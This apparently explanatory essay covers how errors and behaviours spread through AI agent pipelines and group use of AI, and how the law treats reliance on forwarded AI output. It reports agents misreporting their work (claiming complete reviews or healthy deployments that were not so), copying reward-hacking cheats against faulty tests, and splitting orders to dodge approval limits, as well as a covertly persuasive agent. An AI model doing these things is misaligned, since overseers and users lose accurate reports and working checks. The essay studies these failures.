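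Two people seem to question an AI system more when they hear it together. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs hold discussions by video call with a talking AI agent they had designed to be subtly persuasive. In one arrangement, the agent was "at the table" and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed outside until someone invited it in. In the third, each person had to leave the shared call to consult it privately.

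The pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it was present in the shared space, but they also felt obliged to respond to it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence them. When they consulted it privately, each person could choose which of its ideas to pass on, and used it to strengthen their own side of the argument. They didn't notice it persuading them because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. The other person in the pair then faced much the same problem as the director with the one-sided brief. The study included only 18 pairs, so it is weaker evidence of how often this happens than of how it can happen.

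Public threads offer some evidence that people check less once an AI system is available. On X, volunteers write and rate short corrections called Community Notes. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the trend of the previous three months after Grok arrived. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes but caution that they can't show Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no less likely to receive a helpful note, so any effect is more likely to come from volunteers losing interest in general than from their skipping posts that Grok has already answered.

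The change matters because the two checks work differently. X displays a note beneath a post once enough volunteers with differing rating histories rate the note helpful, which took a median of 21 hours in Bobek and colleagues' data. Among posts that eventually got a note, Grok replied before it appeared in 85.7 per cent of cases. Most posts never get a note. In Wack and Warren's main sample, which consisted of posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, only 3.3 per cent displayed one.

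Public correction can also fail when people copy the text elsewhere. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a false note on X about a protest video led to accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC. People had shared a screenshot of the note before volunteers finished rating it. A later rating can remove a note from X, but it can't remove the screenshot. AI systems may also miss corrections. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and received misinformation both before and after it published articles about that content and those claims.

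An AI system can help a group without supplying the facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw six facts about every candidate, four shared with the whole group and two private. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what they knew to identify the best one.

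Some groups had an AI facilitator that could read the discussion but not the candidates' files. It summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of these groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without a facilitator. The result was the same whether the facilitator addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. But when it addressed the whole group, members shared more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without a facilitator.

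Groups with the facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since only a unanimous vote counted as correct, some of the improvement may have come from settling disagreements rather than from better judgement. The facilitator had no facts of its own to get wrong. If it had told the group which candidate was best, members would have needed to check its answer against their own files. The experiment did not test whether they would.

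## How do errors travel when AI agents rely on one another's outputs?

In an agent pipeline, there may be nobody to object to a wrong answer until the work is over, whereas people in a group chat can object, even if they often don't. Suppose the finance director's company replaces the analyst with four agents. One collects steel prices from suppliers' websites, another summarises them, a third compares the suppliers and a fourth drafts a recommendation for the director. If the first agent copies a price from last year's catalogue, the other three can do their jobs correctly and still recommend the wrong supplier. They would find the mistake only by going back to the website, which they haven't been instructed to do.

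### What one agent hands to the next

Agents mostly hand one another text, such as a summary of the work so far, a file, search results or a message that a task is done. When one agent searches the web for another, the second agent normally receives the query, the results and an answer, perhaps with a confidence score. According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), the second agent usually gets no sign that one search may not have been enough, that the results disagreed, or that the answer depended on a single weak source. Hedges can disappear too, as in any summary.

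The receiving model reads everything in its context as text, so "Supplier A charges €710 a tonne" looks the same whether the previous agent found the price on an invoice or estimated it from a trend. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a claim can spread. Some agents use it as a premise, others repeat it, and eventually one stores it in shared memory. An agent that later looks for confirmation will find many statements that agree, but they all come from the same guess. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the result a "false consensus" once adoption of the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

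Some models are better than others at noticing when another agent is unreliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted "scouts". One scout gave false reports at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict a true one. As that rate increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

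An agent's report that a task is done deserves particular suspicion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. In 37 per cent of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond them. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version of the software. The fix and the check were both real, but another agent that read only the report would have continued its work as if the fix were already running.

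In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in a collection. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agents either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. When agents had to delegate to subagents, more reviews covered every file, but 83 to 100 per cent of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates may well be lower in easier work.

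Handoffs can also weaken a requirement without deleting it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent finds that a document needs security approval before it can go to a supplier. The handoff mentions the missing approval only as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. After several rounds of compression, such requirements lost their force in 97.2 per cent of the paper's tests, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent.

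In another set of damaged handoffs, agents chose the forbidden action 81.2 per cent of the time. Restating which approval was missing reduced this only to 73.4 per cent, but adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. The handoff apparently had to spell out what the missing approval meant for the agent's next step.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and turn a remark into a rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked handoff summaries for rules and permissions that the record did not support, and found few. One open-weight model added an unsupported restriction in 1.2 per cent of summaries and an unsupported permission in 0.1 per cent. For a second model, the figures were 2.4 and 1.3 per cent. It is unclear whether the restrictions changed what the next agent did, since the planned test found no significant effect and a later one found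 a fragile effect. When Chu replaced a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining where requirements come from, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of summaries on new tasks.

### Ten stages with a 2 per cent error rate

Small error rates add up over a long chain. If each of ten agents introduces an error with probability 2 per cent and nobody checks anything, the final output is wrong with probability $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18 per cent.

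Now let each agent also catch and correct half of the errors it inherits. If $e_n$ is the share of wrong outputs after stage $n$, then

$$e_n = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.5 \times e_{n-1}.$$

An output from a chain of agents is wrong if the latest agent added an error or missed one it inherited. If each agent adds an error to 2 per cent of its outputs and catches half of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong outputs levels off at 0.02 / 0.51, or about 4 per cent. A chain of a hundred agents therefore has about the same error rate as a chain of ten.

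This is optimistic, because it gives every agent a fresh chance of catching each surviving error. Agents built on similar models tend to miss the same errors. In an extreme case, every agent always catches the same half of the types of error, such as sums that don't add up, and always misses the other half, such as plausible but outdated prices, so an error that gets past one agent gets past all of them.

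| Stages | No checking | Each agent catches half, independently | Each agent catches the same half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% | 19% |

The last two columns are the same after two stages. A company that tests a single handoff will find that the second agent catches half of the first agent's errors, and may conclude that the whole pipeline will settle at 4 per cent. Only a test of the full chain would show whether it does. (The calculation also assumes that agents never "correct" something that was right.)

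### Do different models make different mistakes?

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from experiments in which several models answer the same questions or judge the same items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and that the overlap is greater when both models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Using a better model at each stage should reduce the number of mistakes, but the next agent may be less likely to catch those that remain.

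A standard formula gives the cost of this overlap. If $k$ judges make errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, together they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More judges would barely help, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.39, even a hundred judges are worth fewer than three.

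A checker from another company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged factual claims using the same evidence. A Qwen model and a Gemma model, from different developers, both got 124 claims wrong and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes shared fewer errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a more specialised kind of judge.

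Some of these shared errors may come from problems with the answer key. If the people who labelled an item made a mistake or could reasonably have disagreed, several judges will be marked wrong together. But pipelines often use one model throughout, which should increase the overlap in errors. When Anthropic asked 30 agents running the same model to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

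### Summaries of summaries

Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have studied how stories change as people pass them along. AI researchers now run similar experiments with language models and can check each version against a known original.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the relay. After eight rounds, the relay agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

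Liu then tested the possible causes separately. Changing the agent caused no loss if the new one received the complete record. Cutting the record to 300 characters caused some loss, but most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. The notes by GPT-6.1-Sol then contained 47 per cent of the rules, up from 24 per cent. Telling the writer to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

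Some patterns become apparent only after several rounds. An agent that has seen one late delivery from supplier A can report it, but it cannot tell from that one delivery that the supplier is usually late in winter. If its successor sees only that report, the details of the earlier deliveries are lost by the time there have been enough to show a pattern.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then repeatedly paraphrase their own output. After one rewrite by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 per cent of the sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five rewrites, 40 per cent did. With findings from scientific papers, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

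The share of scientific paraphrases that changed the original's level of certainty fell only from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent with instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. With those instructions, paraphrases increased certainty about as often as they decreased it.

A model's settings may preserve facts without preserving hedges. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), an earlier study of repeated translation, found that controlling the randomness of a model's word choices and restricting its prompt reduced distortion. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty when they removed the randomness altogether.

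Files can also deteriorate when models edit them repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of editing instructions, the second of which should exactly undo the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merge it again. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model had to work from the file the previous session had left. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged 25 per cent of the content on average. Python code was an exception, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Basic tools for editing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them.

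The damage accumulated more slowly than it would have at a constant rate. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after two edits. If it had kept losing the same proportion, it would have scored 56 after 20, but it scored 71.5. This may be partly because the edits came from a short list and recurred, so later ones could repeat damage that earlier ones had already done. Newer models will probably do better, since the much older GPT-4o scored only 14.7. But short tests can hide large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, and far apart after 20, at 48.3 and 64.1.

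### When agents copy what the system accepted

An agent can also learn how to behave from another agent's output, even when the output contains no false claim. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Software usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

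Most experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, while 4 per cent did after seeing only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats.

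Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission. When agents read only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do so, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution failed, which may be why many copied it even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well.

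Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. With the same warning, 82 per cent copied it if the system had already accepted it.

The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly vanished, at 39 and 32 per cent. Short notes lost useful rules in Liu's games, but here they seem to have prevented most of the bad example's effect on the next agent.

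Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2 per cent of the others did. But none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

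These figures should not be added to the error rates for false claims, because the label "accepted" was accurate. The code had passed the visible tests, but the agents wrongly treated that as a reason to break a rule they had been given. Similarly, if a purchasing agent in the supplier pipeline started splitting orders to stay below an approval limit because the system had accepted another agent's split order, checking every fact in the pipeline would not reveal the change.

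### When more agents improve the result

Extra agents help when they catch what the others missed. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains of agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and later agents improved earlier answers. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed or blurred some correct statements along with the unsupported ones. Every agent could see the original question and all earlier answers, which is closer to Liu's full record than to the relay of short notes.

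The design of a team also affects how errors spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for those with a central coordinator. The first figure cannot be a general multiplier of error rates, because an agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time cannot become 17 times as likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent, and uses a separate measure for the extra computing that coordination failures cause. On both measures, teams whose members checked one another's work contained errors better than agents working separately.

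Agents that search in different ways can also find different flaws. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, share what they learned and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents assigned to separate parts of the code found 21. This comparison favors the team, which used about four times as much computing and searched more widely. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both found many flaws that one alone would have missed.

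However, dividing the evidence among agents can make a decision worse. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents different facts about two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that only individual members had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

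The most useful independent check in a pipeline is probably one that goes back to the source. Liu's note-writers did better with the same model and character limit once they could read the full record. The checker also needs instructions on what to look for. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and work records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them. With a procedure for comparing particular kinds of claims with the records, it found 87 per cent and raised fewer false alarms.

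Where checking everything is impractical, agreement between models can help determine what to check. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs that a panel of model judges may be missing the same errors, and sends the riskier approvals to be checked against the source. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that giving less weight to models whose errors overlap produced more accurate verdicts than a simple majority vote.

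### What reaches the person at the end

The finance director receives a paragraph recommending supplier A. It may come from a single agent that worked directly from the invoices or from the last of ten agents. In the worked example, the chance that it is wrong could be 2, 4, 10 or 18 per cent, depending on the number of agents and how they checked one another. The last agent wrote every sentence in the same even style, so the director cannot tell which figure applies.

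An agent's account of its own work may not help readers catch its errors. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed their reviews were complete missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that acknowledged a gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but their reviews gave the reader a reason to look further.

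Asking questions is less useful than it was with a human analyst, because the agent that drafted the recommendation can explain it only from the comparison it received and may never have seen the website. Even software developers, who can often run the code, needed an average of 4.3 further messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time to put things right in the cases that Yang and colleagues followed. The director has nothing to run and may discover the outdated price only when the invoice arrives. Whether the company that deployed the agents must stand by what they said is then a legal question. Checking the price before the order goes out takes about a minute, provided the agents passed on the address of the page it came from.

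## When does the law protect someone who relied on an AI output meant for another?

Few courts have yet dealt with AI outputs that someone passed on, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases in which someone relied on a document that a banker, accountant or surveyor had written for another person. Judges in those cases rarely allowed a claim for a loss just because the writer had been careless. They also considered who the writer had in mind as readers and what the writer expected those readers to use the document for.

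Contracts settle many disputes because they set out who bears a loss. A reader who has no contract with the writer usually has to claim in negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm. Negligence law gives more protection to people who are physically injured than to people who only lose money, for example by buying from the wrong supplier. Lawyers call this second kind of harm "pure economic loss".

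### Careless statements that reached a stranger

In the leading English case, an advertising agency called Hedley Byrne was about to book advertisements for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower could pay. Heller replied favourably, and the agency's bank passed the answer on. The agency lost about £17,000 when Easipower failed.

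In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who gives careless information can owe a duty to a person they have no contract with. The writer must have taken on responsibility for the information, and the reader must have relied on it reasonably. Heller, a bank, had not been told the name of Hedley Byrne, the advertising agency that relied on its answer, but it knew the enquiry was about an advertising contract. The agency still lost, because Heller had given its answer "without responsibility".

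*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) shows how much the purpose matters. Caparo relied on Fidelity's audited accounts when it bought shares in the company and then took it over. It claimed that the accounts, which showed a profit of £1.3 million, should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. Auditors know that investors read accounts, but the House of Lords held that this knowledge did not create a duty to them. The law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can supervise the managers, but Caparo had used the audit to decide whether to buy.

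After *Caparo*, a claimant normally has to show the writer knew that the statement would reach the claimant, individually or as part of an identifiable group, that the claimant would use it for a particular transaction or type of transaction, and that the claimant would probably rely on it. Lawyers treat it as settled that auditors owe no duty of care to a company's potential buyers, and Wong cites this as an established example in *Chatbots duty of care*.

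American judges had reached a similar result in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and gave the importer 32 copies, knowing that it would show them to lenders. The importer was in fact insolvent, and one lender, Ultramares, lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because allowing it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

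If an accountant were liable to everyone who relied on a report, a careless report sold for $1,000 could lead to $10 million in damages, for example if 200 lenders each lost $50,000. An accountant who had to insure against that might charge far more or stop writing reports. This argument against broad liability is even stronger for AI developers, since their systems answer billions of messages a day and anyone can paste an answer anywhere.

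Many American states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of their business or job is liable only to a person or limited group they mean to guide, or to a limited group they know the recipient will pass the information to. The loss must also come from the transaction they had in mind, or one substantially like it. New York is stricter and requires some conduct by the writer that links them to the particular reader.

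Section 552 protects some readers of forwarded text. If an analyst tells a human consultant, "This is for our finance director, who decides on Friday," the consultant knows who will rely on the answer and why. If the analyst types the same sentence into an AI assistant, the sentence is in the model's context, but no one at the developer has read it. Whether the developer then "knows" about the director is unsettled.

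### Reliance letters and restricted reports

Professionals avoid much of this uncertainty by naming who may rely on their work. Suppose a company buying a factory pays an engineer to report on soil pollution, and its bank, which plans to lend against the land, wants to use the report too. The engineer can sign a *reliance letter*, which lets the bank rely on the report as if the engineer had written it for the bank. The letter usually applies the original terms, including any limit on the engineer's liability. If that limit is £1 million for the buyer and the bank together, the engineer and their insurer know the most they might have to pay.

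The engineer may prefer a *non-reliance letter*, in which the bank agrees that it can read the report but cannot sue over it. A *restricted-use report* has a similar effect because the report itself states its purpose and intended readers. British auditors, for instance, commonly write that their report is for the company's members as a body and that they accept no responsibility to anyone else.

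A disclaimer doesn't always prevent liability. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, which passed the report to the buyer with a disclaimer. The surveyor should have noticed that a chimney was unsupported, and it collapsed after the purchase. The House of Lords held that the surveyor owed the buyer a duty of care and that the disclaimer was unreasonable. She had paid for the valuation, and the surveyor knew she would probably rely on it instead of paying for another. The judges said the result might be different for expensive or commercial property, where buyers can be expected to get their own advice.

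An AI answer usually comes with less than any of these documents does. The assistant's on-screen warning that it can make mistakes isn't copied along with the answer, and it names neither a purpose nor a reader. The director cannot get a reliance letter from the model. An analyst or consultant could sign one for an AI-assisted brief, but they would be accepting responsibility for the text and so would have good reason to check it first.

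### The UK Legal Statement of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its final statement on how English law deals with unintended harm caused by AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Technology barristers wrote the statement and concluded that existing law can handle most cases. An AI system is not a legal person, so any claim must be against a person or organisation, and contracts will usually settle who pays.

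Without a contract, a reader who sues over a careless false statement must first show whose statement it was. A business that puts a chatbot on its website implies that it has authorised the chatbot, so a court would probably treat the answers as the business's own, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce thinks the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes.

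People can also adopt an output as their own, and whether they have done so depends on the facts. An analyst who pastes the assistant's paragraphs under their own name and recommends supplier A has surely adopted them. But someone else might simply pass on text as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about whether it is right. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks this person is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

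The exception for passing text on is narrower than it may look, because the sender often knows something about the text. If the analyst knows the prices are from last year, labelling the text "AI-generated" shouldn't protect them. According to the taskforce's January draft, summarised in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, courts will also consider how people used prompts, partly as evidence of what they understood. An analyst who typed "make the case for supplier A" would struggle to claim they thought the answer was balanced.

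However, the exception can favor senders who don't check AI drafts, because a sender who reads and corrects a draft comes closer to adopting it, while one who forwards it unread with a label may owe the reader nothing. Colleagues in the Microsoft survey asked senders to check the work and complained about "please verify". Professionals have less room to avoid liability by not checking, because the taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent.

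A person who has adopted a statement is liable only if they also owe the reader a duty, and the January draft treated this much as older cases do. The person must have taken on responsibility to an identifiable person or group. A developer will generally need to know that someone is likely to act on the information for a known purpose, so the maker of a specialised product is more exposed to liability than the maker of a general-purpose model. The reader's reliance must also be reasonable. HSF Kramer's list of relevant factors includes how the company marketed the tool, whether it was meant for consumers or professionals, and whether anyone disclosed its use. A director who was never told about the AI should therefore find it easier to show that relying on the brief was reasonable.

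Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final statement kept most of the draft's positions but added a section on *contributory negligence*. Under this doctrine, a court can reduce the compensation of a claimant who was partly at fault. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route across soft, tidal sands despite knowing the danger. The driver would probably recover only part of the cost of retrieving the vehicle.

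Courts are more likely to reduce compensation for commercial users than for private ones. Suppose a company overpays by €200,000 because a consultant's AI-assisted brief gave the wrong price but linked to the correct one. If a judge put 30 per cent of the blame on the company for not opening the link, the company would recover €140,000. A reader who received no link and had no reason to doubt the price should lose less of the compensation, or none of it.

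A&O Shearman reports that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, when the facts are uncertain because the defendant failed to keep information. A consultancy that deleted the conversation behind a disputed brief could therefore be worse off than one that kept it, even if the conversation was embarrassing.

The statement does not bind judges. Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive, and Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker belonged to the expert group behind the new statement, so may be inclined to rate it highly. Like Heller's bankers, the taskforce included a disclaimer, quoted in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026): "nothing in it should be relied upon as being relevant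 to any particular circumstances".

### *Moffatt*, where the chatbot was talking to the claimant

The best-known chatbot case is easier than the director's because the person who lost money was the one who had asked the chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page containing that policy.

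In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the dispute for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission".

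Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff's terms but did not provide the relevant part, so the decision doesn't show what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have had.

Suppose Moffatt had sent a screenshot of the answer to a cousin, who then bought a ticket and asked for the same discount. The cousin would be an Air Canada customer too, and the airline would know that bereaved relatives often travel together. But the chatbot never answered the cousin. HSF Kramer reports that a developer may be liable to a group, such as visitors to a website, even if it doesn't know about a particular user. That would cover Moffatt more clearly than the cousin. If the cousin had instead used the screenshot to advise clients of a travel agency, *Caparo* suggests the claim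 would probably fail.

A German court has since taken a similar view of who is responsible for a chatbot. DLA Piper (2026) describes the case, which concerned misleading commercial practices. The court held two doctors, the managing directors of a company, responsible for false claims by the company's chatbot, regardless of what data the system had used. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, ordered an end to the claims, and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision.

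### *Walters*, where the reader had been warned

A warning or the reader's own knowledge that an output may be wrong can help a developer defeat a claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely said that it accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, which protects the person a statement describes rather than the person who reads it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025).

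The journalist was unusually hard to mislead. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, and took an hour and a half to establish that the summary was wrong. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that the judge also found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate.

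If the journalist had pasted the summary into an email to an editor, the editor might have had neither the warnings nor the background. The reasoning in *Walters* would help OpenAI less if the editor believed the summary. But OpenAI might argue that the journalist caused the misunderstanding by removing the warnings.

### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI over court filings that a ChatGPT user made against the insurer. Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with the company in January 2024, and a court dismissed her lawsuit permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that she had given up that right. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged and helped her to file a motion to reopen the case anyway. Her filings included invented court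 decisions, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

The insurer, Nippon Life, wants $10.3 million from OpenAI and an end to ChatGPT's legal services. Courts can sanction people who file invented cases, as in *Noland*, but Nippon Life is seeking compensation from the developer. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her misuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. Nippon Life's loss came from paying lawyers to respond, and none of its claims requires it to have believed anything ChatGPT wrote.

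To win the first claim, Nippon Life must prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Proving knowledge is difficult for the same reason as under section 552, because telling a chatbot about a contract is not obviously the same as telling the company that built it. Nippon Life argues that a court can infer intent when a developer knows that users are breaking the rules and takes steps that materially contribute to it.

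OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It also argued that the complaint should be against people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The licensing claim has a further weakness. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) considers a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on an older law, originally for unlicensed individuals.

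The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A win for Nippon Life would help people who must spend money answering AI-assisted letters, claims or motions, but it would do little for the finance director, who lost money by believing the brief and cannot point to a broken contract or an abuse of the courts.

### When an AI agent's words bind its deployer

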